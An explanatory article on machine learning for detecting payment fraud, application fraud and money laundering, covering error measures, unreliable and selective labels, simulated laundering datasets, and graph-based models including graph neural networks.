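# Machine learning for detecting money laundering and financial fraud: accuracy, false alarms, fairness and explanation

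## How do banks look for fraud and money laundering, and where do models come in?

Banks screen payments and applications for signs of crime, partly to prevent theft and partly because the law requires it. A large bank handles far more payments than its staff could read, so software first picks out a small share of payments, applications or customers, which the bank then blocks, refuses or passes to an investigator. For a long time, this software consisted mainly of rules that people wrote by hand. Many banks now also use statistical models, either alongside those rules or in place of some of them. These models use past cases to find what the criminal ones had in common, and score new cases accordingly.

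Practitioners use the term "financial crime" for several problems, which differ in who notices the crime, how long the bank has to decide, and who loses money.

### Payment fraud, application fraud and money laundering

In card and payment fraud, someone spends from another person's account or tricks the account holder into sending money. The victim usually notices and complains, so the bank learns fairly soon which payments were fraudulent. But when a shopper pays at the till, the bank's system has only milliseconds to approve or decline the payment, which is too little time for a person to review it.

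Such fraud is a small share of all payments but adds up to a large sum. The EBA (2025), the European Union's banking authority, put it at €4.2 billion in the European Economic Area in 2024, or about 0.002% of the value of all transactions. According to the ECB, the European Central Bank, which compiled the figures with the EBA, fraud made up 0.033% of the value of card payments and 0.001% of the value of credit transfers, the ordinary payments from one bank account to another. Fraudulent transfers still came to more in total, €2.5 billion compared with €1.3 billion for cards, because people move so much more money by transfer.

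In application fraud, somebody applies for an account, a card or a loan under a false identity, or with false statements about income or work. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) describes this at a large consumer bank that opens accounts online. The fraudster impersonates a real person or invents one, opens an account, and then quickly uses up the credit line or receives illicit payments through the account. Nobody can trace the fraudster afterwards, so the bank bears the whole loss. Between 0.85% and 1.5% of that bank's applications were fraudulent, depending on the month. An applicant can wait longer than a shopper at a till, so the bank has time for extra checks, but it may not discover the fraud until the debt goes unpaid.

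Money laundering means moving the proceeds of crime so that they appear to have a lawful origin. Usually nobody complains, because the sender and the recipient both want the payment to go through, and the victims of the original crime may have no dealings with the bank. A single laundering payment can look ordinary, and suspicion tends to arise only from a pattern that builds up over weeks. The bank's decision also takes weeks, and its main legal duty is to report its suspicions to the authorities.

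The three crimes overlap. A scammer needs somewhere to send the stolen money, and often uses a money mule, a person who passes criminal funds through their account, knowingly or not. The scammer can also use an account that a fraudster opened under an invented name.

### From a payment to a report

Suppose the owner of a small café pays $3,000 in cash into the business account, and does so ten times in fifteen days. US banks must report to the government any cash transactions by a customer that exceed $10,000 in a day. Splitting a large sum into smaller deposits avoids those reports, a practice that investigators call structuring. The bank's software has a rule for this: add up small cash deposits over a fortnight or so and flag any account where the total is large. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* lists a filter with almost exactly these figures among its typical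 examples. (The FFIEC is the council through which US bank supervisors coordinate their examinations, and BSA stands for the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering.)

The rule produces an alert, which is a customer, account or payment that a rule or model has singled out for review. Bakhshinejad, Nguyen and colleagues, in *A Graph-Based Deep Learning Model for the Anti-Money Laundering Task*, divide what follows into stages. An investigator first takes a quick look and dismisses the alert if there is an innocent explanation. There often is one, since an inheritance, a gift or the sale of a house will all cause unusual activity in an account. If doubt remains, the alert becomes a case, and an investigator goes through the account in depth. For the café, that means comparing the deposits with the know-your-customer (KYC) data, the bank's record of who the customer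 is and what the account is for. The investigator might find that the café reported modest takings when it opened the account, and that the cash is sent on within a day to a company with no connection to catering. More senior staff then check the findings and recommend a report. A designated officer or committee decides whether to report and records the reasons either way.

The report is a suspicious activity report (SAR), and in the United States it goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), issued against Bank of America in October 2026, restates the legal test. A bank must report transactions that add up to at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any one of the following:

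- the money comes from illegal activity, or the transaction serves to disguise such money;
- the customer has designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting or record-keeping rules;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for this customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

The café's deposits appear to meet the second condition and probably meet the third. "Has reason to suspect" also covers a bank that had the facts in its records but drew no conclusion from them.

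A bank also does not have to establish that a crime took place before it files a SAR. The FFIEC leaves that to law enforcement and calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment". A SAR therefore records a suspicion, which causes problems when people train models on SARs as if they were proven crimes.

The bank generally has 30 calendar days to file a report after it first detects facts that may justify one. If it has not identified a suspect, the federal regulation *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR) allows up to 30 more days. According to the FFIEC, the period begins only when a review has given the bank reason to regard the activity as suspicious, not when the alert appears, and the bank need only complete that review in a "reasonable" time. Several weeks can therefore pass between the café owner's last deposit and the report, which the bank is not allowed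 to tell the owner about.

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million SARs from banks and all other filers, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Investigators mostly use them as a searchable database, and ran more than 63.9 million searches that year across SARs and the other reports that the Act requires. Criminal investigators at the US tax authority found at least one such report on the main subject in 88.6% of the cases they opened, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with one. The café owner's SAR is therefore more likely to help an existing investigation than to start one.

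### Fixed rules and trained models

A rule is a written condition, such as flagging any account that takes in more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Staff can read the rule and see why it produced an alert. But a rule misses activity just below its limit. The FFIEC describes a bank that discovers its cash filter responds only above $10,000, and so misses customers who deposit slightly less, as people who structure deposits commonly do. The bank can add a second rule for these customers, or set different limits for different groups of customers. Each rule still combines only a few facts, though, and a criminal who guesses the limit can stay below it.

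A model is trained on past cases. Each case has a set of measurements, called features, such as the amount, the age of the account and the number of payments in the last hour, and a label that marks it as criminal or innocent. A training program adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model then produces a score for each new case, and the bank acts on scores above a threshold it chooses. Often, rules raise the alerts and a model then ranks them for the investigators.

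Many of these models consist of decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the account is less than a month old or whether most of the money left within a day of arriving. Each answer leads to another question or to an endpoint, where the score is the share of past cases at that endpoint that were criminal. The training program chooses the question at each branch by trying many and keeping the one that best separates criminal from innocent cases. A small tree is easy to read but rather crude, while a very large one tends to fit chance patterns in the training data that will not recur.

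A gradient-boosted ensemble gets around this by adding up many small trees, often hundreds. The first tree gives rough scores. The training program fits the second tree to the errors that the first has left, adds a fraction of its output to the running score, fits a third tree to the errors that still remain, and so on:

new score = old score + (learning rate × output of the next tree)

The learning rate is a small number, such as 0.1, that limits how much each tree counts. "Gradient" refers to how the program measures the remaining errors, by calculating in which direction, and how strongly, each case's score would have to move to reduce the total error fastest. The sum of several hundred trees is usually far more accurate than one tree, but it is too complex for a person to read.

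Boosted trees suit the tables of mixed numbers and categories that banks keep, and they are generally the benchmark for newer methods. Jesus and colleagues used LightGBM, a popular boosting program, to decide which facts about an applicant to keep in their data. They trained 200 LightGBM models and kept the features that were most important in the five best models.

### Counting the errors

Any of these systems can make two kinds of error. A false positive, or wrongful flag, is an innocent payment or customer that the system flags. A false negative, or missed case, is a criminal one that it does not flag. The table shows invented results for 100,000 account applications, of which 1,000 are fraudulent.

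| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 600 | 400 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 (false positives) | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,550 | 94,450 | 100,000 |

The standard measures all come from these counts:

- The base rate is the share of all cases that are criminal before any model gets to work: 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%.
- Recall is the share of criminal cases that the model flags: 600 out of 1,000, or 60%.
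- The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags: 4,950 out of 99,000, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 600 out of 5,550, or about 11%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here comes to about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Two of the figures are realistic. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), a study of account-opening fraud at a large retail bank, reports that about 1% of applications were fraudulent. *FairGBM* (2022) describes a European bank that required its model to block at most 5% of legitimate applicants.

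Accuracy, the share of all cases that a model gets right, is close to useless here. The model in the table is right 94.65% of the time, but a model that flagged nobody would be right 99% of the time and catch no fraud. Researchers still report accuracy. Bakhshinejad and colleagues list four earlier models for detecting money laundering, with reported accuracies between 81% and 99%. All four were built on a simulated set of payments in which about one in a thousand is criminal. Flagging nothing would have scored 99.9% on that data, though some of the four may have been tested on a more balanced selection.

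The false positive rate, which is the share of honest cases that are flagged, is also easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false. Bakhshinejad and colleagues put the share of false alerts at 95% to 98% for the rule-based systems that banks use against laundering, but give no source. That range means that precision is between 2% and 5%. A system can have precision that low and still flag few honest customers. In the table, for example, 89% of the flags are wrong, but only 5% of honest applicants are flagged.

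Precision is low mainly because fraud is rare. If the same model, with the same recall and false positive rate, screened 100,000 applications of which only 100 were fraudulent, it would catch 60 of them and wrongly flag 4,995 honest people. Precision would fall from 11% to about 1.2%. Real base rates vary at least this much. In *Quantum Machine Learning for Few-Shot Impersonation Detection in Digital Account Opening* (2026), the records from one bank contain 8 confirmed impersonations among 3,419 accounts, or 0.23%. A precision figure from one bank or dataset is therefore of little use to another bank unless their base rates match.

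The F1 score has a different weakness in that it weights precision and recall equally. Bakhshinejad and colleagues reject it for laundering because they consider a missed case far worse than a wasted investigation. Whether that is true depends on who bears the harm. A wrongful flag leaves an innocent customer with a declined payment, a refused account or an unexplained inquiry, and the bank loses staff time and sometimes the customer. The bank bears the loss from a missed application fraud, but the victim often bears the loss from a missed payment fraud. The EBA found that customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024.

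A missed case of laundering harms the victims of the underlying crime, but it costs the bank very little unless a regulator concludes that its whole system was deficient. The FFIEC accepts that no bank can detect everything, and tells examiners not to criticise a bank that followed its procedures and decided not to file a report, unless the failure to file was significant or in bad faith. Penalties can be very large when regulators do find the system at fault. In October 2026 the U.S. Treasury announced more than $1.21 billion in penalties against Bank of America.

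## What are the models trained on, and how far can the labels be trusted?

Card fraud labels come mainly from customers, who dispute payments they did not make. These disputes arrive late but are mostly right. Money laundering labels come from the bank's own investigators, who judge only the cases that the existing system has flagged and seldom learn whether their judgments were correct.

### Where the labels come from

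When a cardholder disputes a payment, the bank labels it as fraud, and it treats undisputed payments as honest. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) describes this feedback as a key advantage. It gives banks labels for card fraud that are close to the truth. Banks detect most card fraud quickly, whereas most laundering goes undetected.

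The feedback takes time, though. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that investigators can check only a few alerts, and that the bank learns about other frauds when customers report them, perhaps several days later. Customers who read only their monthly statement may take weeks, and some rarely check at all. If a bank trains a model on last week's payments, some of the fraud will still be labelled legitimate, but waiting for customers' reports means the model learns from older types of fraud.

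Blocking a payment also makes it harder to find out whether it was fraudulent. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that automatic blocks remove the complaints that would otherwise have supplied labels. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* describes the same problem in account opening, where the bank eventually finds out which accepted applicants were fraudsters but never verifies the applications it classified as fraud. If the bank later trains a new model on those refusals as though they were confirmed fraud, any legitimate applications it refused by mistake will be labelled as fraud in the training data.

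Customers don't usually complain to their bank about laundering as they do about fraud, so the usual label is the decision to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020) observe in *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* that a bank rarely finds out whether a suspect was guilty. In Norway, where they did their work, a reported customer can carry on as usual, so the bank may report the same person several times. According to *AMLgentex* (2025), banks rarely learn of a conviction promptly, if at all. Investigators can also close a case wrongly, which leaves a launderer labelled as innocent in the training data.

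Banks only have to report suspicion, so Jullum and colleagues train their model to predict what investigators would report. This is a reasonable way to save investigators' time, but the model will also learn the investigators' mistakes.

### How unexamined laundering comes to count as innocent

Another problem is that the bank knows the outcome only for cases that somebody chose to investigate. Researchers call this selective labels.

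1. The old rules flag some accounts.
2. Investigators examine those accounts and report some of them.
3. The bank labels the reported accounts as criminal and all the others as innocent, including those that nobody examined.
4. The training program adjusts the model to give high scores to accounts like the reported ones and low scores to the rest.
5. The bank tests the model on later records that it has labelled in the same way.

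An invented example shows the effect on recall. A bank has 100,000 accounts, of which 200 are used to launder money. Its rules flag 2,000 accounts, including 60 of those 200, and investigators recognise all 60. The other 140 are among the 98,000 accounts nobody examined. The bank compares two models.

| | Known launderers caught (of 60) | Unexamined launderers caught (of 140) | Recall the bank measures | True recall |
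|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 54 | 14 | 90% | 34% |
| Model B | 45 | 70 | 75% | 57.5% |

Model A is very good at finding the kinds of launderers the old rules flagged, and the bank will probably choose it. Model B catches 115 launderers to model A's 68, but the bank's records list 70 of those 115 as false positives, so model B's measured precision is also too low. Measured recall would be accurate only if a model found the unexamined launderers as easily as the known ones. We have little reason to expect this, because the launderers the rules missed probably differ from those they caught.

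The bank could investigate a random sample of unflagged accounts, but in this example 1,000 investigations would find only one or two launderers. Because launderers are so rare, accounts drawn at random from the unexamined group are nearly all innocent and make good innocent examples. Most of the damage to the model's training comes from the kinds of laundering that are missing from the criminal examples.

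### What difference the training cases made at DNB

Jullum and colleagues had unusually complete records from DNB, Norway's largest bank, covering April 2014 to December 2016. They knew which alerts staff had dismissed after a quick look, which had become cases, and which cases investigators had reported. They added a random selection of normal transactions that had never raised an alert.

| Group | Training transactions | Test transactions |
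|---|---|---|
| Normal, never flagged | 13,782 | 2,410 |
| Alert dismissed | 12,746 | 2,186 |
| Case examined but not reported | 1,036 | 224 |
| Reported | 603 | 147 |

The researchers trained boosted trees on transactions up to June 2016 and tested them on the following six months. Most of the features summarised the sender's and receiver's transactions over the previous two months. A few recorded how often those parties' earlier transactions had led to alerts or reports, so the old system's judgements became inputs to the new model.

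They then compared three training sets of equal size: one drawn from all four groups, one without the dismissed alerts and unreported cases, and one without the normal transactions. Their main measure was the AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen reported transaction above a randomly chosen unreported one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

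| Training set | AUC on all test transactions | AUC on alerted transactions only |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 0.907 | 0.822 |
| Without dismissed alerts and unreported cases | 0.852 | 0.706 |
| Without normal transactions | 0.872 | 0.819 |

Leaving dismissed alerts out of the training data did the most harm, although Jullum and colleagues describe this as common practice and suggest that some banks may not store such alerts. A model trained only on reported and normal transactions learns what makes a transaction unusual, but not why investigators report one unusual transaction and dismiss another. The model trained this way therefore gave far too many dismissed alerts a high probability of being reported.

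Investigators following the ranking of the model trained on all four groups would also have checked 36% fewer transactions than under the bank's system to find 95% of the reported transactions, and 51% fewer to find 80%.

These savings come from a test set in which about half the transactions had raised alerts, a far higher share than in a bank's ordinary traffic. Jullum and colleagues expect slightly better results in real use, since normal transactions are easier to rule out. But the study measures how efficiently a model can find what the bank had already found. Only a transaction that raised an alert could enter the reported group, so the old system had perfect recall by construction. If the model gave a high score to laundering that nobody had examined, the study counted it as an error.

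AI agents that build models can run into the same problem. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test on simulated company data, an agent had to work out which of 308 couriers were stealing orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the company's past deactivations and confirmed theft cases as labels and reached an AUC of 0.932 against them. Those labels were reliable in one direction only, and the company's data contained better evidence. The agent noted that the labels were only proxies, and its instructions had recommended using them.

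### Can a model cope with wrong labels?

Since nobody knows the true labels in a bank's records, researchers tend to start with simulated data, where the true labels are known, and add errors to them. Bergquist (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering with Unreliable Labels*, used three datasets of increasing difficulty, removing some labels and flipping 10% or 25% of others. Graph neural networks, which use information about both an account and its neighbours, coped better than simpler models. *AMLgentex* offers a simulator with such errors built in. One type wrongly flags random accounts connected to known launderers, much as an investigator might suspect people because of their connections.

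It is unclear how far such results apply to a bank. If labels are wrong at some fixed rate, the training data still contain correct examples of every kind of laundering. But selective labels can leave the model with no examples of a whole kind. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) similarly argues that undetected fraud by companies mislabels cases in one direction only, as legitimate, that these errors depend on the case and its neighbours, and that existing methods for wrong labels do not fully handle them.

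### Why most research uses simulated payments

Few researchers see a bank's records. In *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*, Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2023) point out that payments can reveal a person's sexuality, religion and politics, and that attackers have repeatedly identified people in supposedly anonymous data. Some of these researchers worked at Spar Nord, a Danish bank that generally refuses requests for its data. Public data on real payment networks comes mainly from cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin. Even a researcher inside a bank sees only that bank's part of a scheme that may run through several banks.

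Altman and colleagues, mostly at IBM, therefore built AMLworld, a simulated economy of people, companies and banks. Its inhabitants earn salaries, buy goods, pay suppliers and draw pensions, at rates that the researchers set from public statistics. A few are criminals with income from nine sources, such as drugs, extortion and smuggling. They move this money through the banks and eventually spend it. Some of the movements follow eight patterns that AMLworld takes from an earlier simulator, AMLSim:

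- In a fan-out, one account pays many others, and in a fan-in, many accounts pay one.
- In a gather-scatter, one account collects from many and then pays many. In a scatter-gather, one account pays many intermediaries, which all pay the same final account.
- In a cycle, the money returns to the account it started from. In the "random" pattern, it passes along a chain of accounts and does not return.
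- In a bipartite pattern, one set of accounts pays another set, and a stack adds a further layer.

The simulator labels payments by tracing criminal money from one account to the next. If A pays B $100 in criminal money, B passes $50 of it to C, and C passes $25 of that to D, all three payments count as laundering. The labels therefore cover every laundering payment, which no bank's labels can do, but they also include payments an investigator would not report. In one dataset of 176 million payments, 100,604 are laundering, and only about a fifth of those belong to one of the eight patterns. The rest look like ordinary business, such as a criminal boss paying employees or buying supplies. A bank would have little reason to suspect many of these payments, so a model that misses them may still do what the bank needs.

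To check whether this dataset is realistic, Altman and colleagues compared it with a study of a large Italian bank. In both, about one payment in 21,000 belonged to a gather-scatter or scatter-gather pattern. But the Italian figure counts only the patterns the researchers found, while AMLworld's counts all of them. If the Italian study missed many, AMLworld contains too few to be realistic.

### What Tide and TransXion change

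Two simulators from 2026 were built in response to faults in earlier ones. *Tide* (van den Beukel, Rožanec and Varbanescu, 2026) criticises AMLSim for offering little control over when payments happen. IBM released AMLworld's data but not the program that generates it, so researchers cannot add new patterns.

Tide defines each laundering pattern by the timing of its transactions as well as the network they form. In the front-business pattern, for instance, a company deposits cash at several banks and sends 80% to 100% of it abroad half an hour to six hours later. The other four patterns are repeated transfers overseas, rapid movement of funds into and out of an account, synchronised deposits by seemingly unrelated people, and round trips through intermediaries.

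Tide also addresses leakage, which occurs when an unintended pattern in the simulated data reveals the labels. If only criminals in a simulation deposit cash, a model can score well by flagging every cash deposit. Tide therefore gives honest customers bursts of payments, chains of transfers and cash deposits just under $10,000, and gives criminals ordinary payments at the same rate as everyone else.

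*TransXion* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies two other weaknesses. Most public datasets contain almost no information about who the customers are, so a model cannot detect when a payment is unusual for a particular customer. Simulators also insert laundering from a fixed set of templates, so a model may learn the templates and fail to detect laundering that doesn't match them.

TransXion has about 3 million payments among 50,000 people and merchants, each with a profile that shapes their normal behaviour. An AI agent creates the laundering by editing existing criminal patterns. It adds intermediaries, merges or splits accounts, and changes amounts or times. Its training rewards edits that make the laundering harder for a detection model to find. The program then places each pattern among accounts with suitable profiles.

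XGBoost, a boosting program like LightGBM, had a lower F1 score on TransXion (0.24) than on AMLworld (0.40) or AMLSim (0.92). But a harder dataset is not necessarily more realistic. Chen and colleagues call their starting patterns "real illicit subgraphs" without explaining where they came from, and the agent optimised its edits against a detection model, which real launderers usually cannot access. Some of the low scores may also reflect poor training. LightGBM had an AUC of 0.41 on TransXion, worse than guessing, and only 0.49 on AMLSim, where XGBoost had 0.99.

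### What a simulated score says about a real bank

Jensen and colleagues built SynthAML, a dataset that allows a rare direct test of whether models trained on artificial alerts work on real ones. They took 20,000 real alerts from Spar Nord, each marked as reported or dismissed, and fitted a statistical model to the customers' transactions. They used this model to generate artificial alerts with similar properties. They then trained six types of model on the artificial alerts and tested them on the real ones.

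The best model trained on the artificial data reached an AUC of 0.645 on the real alerts, compared with 0.756 for the best model trained on real data. The six types of model trained on artificial data ranked in the same order on artificial and real test data, which Jensen and colleagues take as evidence that results transfer. But the order changed when they trained the models on real data, as a bank would. Logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum of the features, fell from first to third, behind LightGBM and another tree-based method. The test conditions were also favourable, because the artificial data drew on alerts from the same period as the real test data. SynthAML has the same selective labels as its source, since it includes only customers who raised at least one alert.

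Scores on data from fully simulated economies depend heavily on the designers' choices. On two medium-sized AMLworld datasets, XGBoost's F1 score was 0.66 where one payment in 905 was laundering, but 0.28 where it was one in 1,948 and the patterns stretched over a longer time. Tide's designers used detection scores to set the difficulty, so that they could disguise the patterns more if models found them too easily, or less if models found almost nothing. A middling score on Tide therefore partly reflects the difficulty its designers were aiming for.

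Even the ranking of methods can change from one simulator to another. Altman and colleagues gave their boosted trees extra features that describe the network around each payment, such as the number of cycles it belongs to, and these models were among the best on AMLworld. On Tide, the same kind of features made boosted trees worse. In the Tide dataset with less laundering, adding them lowered LightGBM's area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that suits rare crimes, from 0.78 to 0.21. Van den Beukel and colleagues suggest that the features did not fit the laundering patterns they had planted in the data.

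Simulated data are still useful for questions that need complete labels. A researcher can measure true recall, check whether a method can find a given pattern, or hide some labels and see how much performance drops. A method that cannot find a simple cycle in a simulation is unlikely to find one in a bank's payments. But a bank cannot use a simulated score to estimate how much laundering a model would catch among its own customers, or how many of them it would wrongly flag. Van den Beukel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check their patterns against real laundering. To estimate those figures, a bank has to test the model on its own payments, where the only labels are its investigators' past decisions.

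## How does a model find laundering in a graph of transactions?

A bank stores payments as rows in a table, and the rows that make up one laundering scheme may lie thousands of lines apart. A transaction graph connects them by making each account a point and each payment an arrow from payer to payee, labelled with details such as the date and amount. The eight payments below come from an illustration by Altman and colleagues, with new letters for the accounts.

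| Date | Payer | Payee | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May | P (Bank 1) | R (Bank 1) | $1,400 |
| 15 May | Q (Bank 2) | R (Bank 1) | €710 |
| 18 May | T (Bank 3) | R (Bank 1) | $950 |
| 1 June | R (Bank 1) | S (Bank 3) | CHF 1,200 |
| 27 June | T (Bank 3) | S (Bank 3) | €2,300 |
| 7 July | S (Bank 3) | P (Bank 1) | $1,100 |
| 14 July | Q (Bank 2) | T (Bank 3) | $650 |
| 20 July | T (Bank 3) | S (Bank 3) | $2,500 |

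Two arrows run from T to S, because T paid S twice. Mathematicians call this a directed multigraph, because every arrow has a direction and several arrows can join the same two accounts. Merging the two arrows and adding up the amounts would lose the separate dates and currencies.

### What the typologies look like

These eight payments already contain four of the patterns described earlier, which researchers call typologies:

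- P, Q and T all pay R, which is a fan-in.
- T pays both R and S, which is a fan-out.
- Q pays R and T, and both of them pay S. This is a scatter-gather, with R and T as the intermediaries.
- P pays R, R pays S, and S pays P, which is a cycle.

The size of a fan-in is the number of different payers, not the number of payments. S receives three payments from two accounts, so its fan-in has size two.

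Innocent payments also form these shapes. When a company pays its staff and they all shop at the same supermarket, the payments form a scatter-gather. In *Provably Powerful Graph Neural Networks for Directed Multigraphs*, Egressy, von Niederhäusern and colleagues (2023) point out that such patterns are common among honest customers, so a model has to learn which combinations of them are suspicious. Bank 3 also has no record of P's payment to R, so it cannot see that the money moved in a cycle.

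### Counting patterns and giving the counts to boosted trees

The simpler way to use the graph is to count the patterns around each payment and add the counts to the table as extra columns. Boosted trees can then use the counts like any other feature. *Graph Feature Preprocessor* (Blanuša, Cravero Baraja and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that does this as payments arrive. It keeps recent payments in memory as a graph, adds each new batch, and deletes payments that are too old.

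Fan-ins and fan-outs are easy to count, because the program already stores a list of each account's payers and payees. A scatter-gather takes more work. When T pays S on 20 July, the program checks whether T is an intermediary:

1. It looks up who has paid T, and finds Q.
2. It lists everyone Q has paid: R and T.
3. It lists everyone who has paid S: R and T.
4. The two lists share at least two accounts, so it records a scatter-gather from Q to S.

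It then checks in a similar way whether S is an intermediary in some other scatter-gather. For cycles, it follows chains of payments to see whether any return to where they started. A payment's finished row might show that the payment belongs to four scatter-gathers with three intermediaries each and two long cycles. The program also adds statistics about both accounts, such as the total, average and variance of the amounts they have sent and received.

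On a small dataset from AMLworld, the simulated economy described earlier, LightGBM had an F1 score of 0.21 when given only the basic details of each payment. Adding fan-in and fan-out counts raised the score to 0.51, then cycles and scatter-gathers raised it to 0.55, and account statistics to 0.63. Most of the gain came from knowing how many different accounts each party deals with, which hardly requires a graph. The program is also fast, processing a batch of 128 payments in 30 milliseconds on average.

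The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to decide in advance which patterns to count. Results on AMLworld make it look better than it is, because the patterns the program counts are largely the ones the simulator plants. Similar features did poorly on Tide, which is consistent with this.

Tariq and Hassani (2026), in *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation*, rely less on named patterns. Their method, which they developed at the Dutch bank ING and Eindhoven University of Technology, describes the community of accounts around each account and how money flows through it. To find communities, it gives each link between a payer and a payee a weight:

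weight = (amount sent ÷ everything the payer sends) + (amount sent ÷ everything the payee receives)

If R sends 30% of its outgoing money to S, and this makes up half of what S receives, the weight is 0.8. A link therefore has a high weight if it carries a large share of either the sender's outgoing money or the receiver's incoming money.

The method then follows money from each account through up to five payments and measures how much of it is passed on. If one account pays $1,000 to another, which then sends out $5,000, only $1,000 counts as passed on. These measurements help distinguish accounts where money starts, accounts that pass it on, and accounts where it ends up.

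Tariq and Hassani's model reached an F1 score of 0.79 with the full set of features, on the dataset where Blanuša and colleagues reached at most 0.65. The new features do not account for the whole difference, because Tariq and Hassani's model scored 0.48 with basic payment details alone, more than twice what Blanuša and colleagues reported for their own model with basic details.

### How a graph neural network passes messages

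A graph neural network (GNN) does not need a list of patterns. It starts with a set of numbers for each account and updates them in rounds, using the numbers of neighbouring accounts. In the standard version for directed graphs, one round looks like this:

a(v) = AGGREGATE of h(u), for every account u that has paid v

new h(v) = UPDATE(h(v), a(v))

h(v) is the set of numbers the network currently holds for account v, and each h(u) is a "message" from an account that paid v. AGGREGATE combines the messages without regard to their order, for example by adding them up or taking the largest. UPDATE is a small neural network whose weights change during training. The messages can also include details of each payment, such as the amount.

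In a small scatter-gather, account A pays B, C and D, which all pay E. To keep the arithmetic simple, each account holds one number that starts at 1, AGGREGATE adds up the messages, and UPDATE adds the sum to the account's old number.

| Account | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| B, C and D (each) | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| E | 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 4 + 6 = 10 |

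A's number never changes, because nobody pays it. In round 1, E receives a 1 from each of its three payers, B, C and D. In round 2 it receives a 2 from each, because someone has paid them. Information moves one payment further in each round, so E needs two rounds to receive anything that depends on A.

Suppose B, C and D instead have separate sources, with A1 paying B, A2 paying C and A3 paying D. Each source stays at 1, just as A did. B, C and D again go from 1 to 2 to 3, and E again goes from 1 to 4 to 10. More rounds or a more complicated UPDATE would not help, because every message that reaches E is the same in both graphs. The network therefore has to give E the same score in both, even though only the graph with a single source contains a scatter-gather.

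The problem disappears if the sources differ in some way the network can use, such as their account numbers. But Egressy and colleagues warn that a model can memorise the numbers of criminal accounts, which doesn't help it with accounts it has never seen. They also tried giving every account its own random number, but this did not improve a plain network's detection of scatter-gathers.

### Three changes that remove the ambiguity

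Egressy and colleagues instead combine three changes that other researchers had proposed separately.

**Reverse messages.** The network also sends messages from payee to payer and aggregates these separately from the ordinary ones. A now receives three reverse messages, while A1, A2 and A3 receive one each, and this difference reaches E two rounds later.

Reverse messages are not always enough to identify the scheme from A to E. For example, three sources might each pay three intermediaries, and three final accounts might each collect from one intermediary of every source. Each source pays three accounts and each final account has three payers, as in the scheme from A to E, so all the messages are the same. However, no final account receives money from one source by two routes.

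The network marks E, the account under study, with an extra number called an ego ID that sets it apart from every other account. After one round of reverse messages, the numbers for B, C and D record that they have paid E. After a second round, the numbers for A record that three of its payees have paid E. In the larger arrangement, each source has only one such payee. Two rounds of ordinary messages carry this difference back to E.

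**Numbered links.** A plain network has trouble telling whether two payments came from one account or two. This method numbers each account's payers 1, 2, 3 and so on, in order of their first payment, and numbers its payees the same way. Repeat payments from one payer carry the same number. In the table of eight payments, R is payer 1 for S and T is payer 2, so both of T's payments to S carry a 2. The highest number on an account's incoming payments is the number of different payers.

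With all three changes, a network can in principle give every connected account a unique label. Egressy and colleagues use this to prove that a sufficiently large network with enough rounds can detect any directed pattern. In a simplified version of the labelling, the marked account E starts with the label 1. It sends each neighbour a label made of its own label and the number of the link between them, so B, C and D become 1-1, 1-2 and 1-3. They then send A the labels 1-1-1, 1-2-1 and 1-3-1, and A keeps the smallest. If B, C and D instead have three different sources, each source receives only one label, and the three labels differ.

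Egressy and colleagues tested whether a network learns to do this in practice, using random graphs of 8,192 accounts. The patterns in these graphs arose by chance, so the network could not detect them from traces of artificial insertion. They added the changes one after another to a standard network called GIN, and call the complete version Multi-GIN. The table gives F1 scores for identifying accounts that belong to each pattern, or that have a large enough fan-in or fan-out.

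| Network | Fan-in | Fan-out | Cycle of four | Scatter-gather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| With reverse messages | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| With numbered links as well | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| With marking as well (Multi-GIN) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Reverse messages let the model detect fan-outs, as the theory predicts, but detecting cycles and scatter-gathers required all three changes. The 0.69 for cycles is no better than the score a model would get by flagging every account, because about 53% of the accounts belonged to a cycle of four.

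Marking helped much less on AMLworld's simulated payments. On one small dataset, reverse messages and numbered links raised GIN's F1 score from 0.29 to 0.57, and marking added almost nothing. One likely reason is that these networks ran for only two rounds, too few to follow a long cycle. Multi-GIN caught 90% of the laundering payments in scatter-gathers, compared with 51% for plain GIN, but only 51% of those in cycles, compared with 44% for plain GIN.

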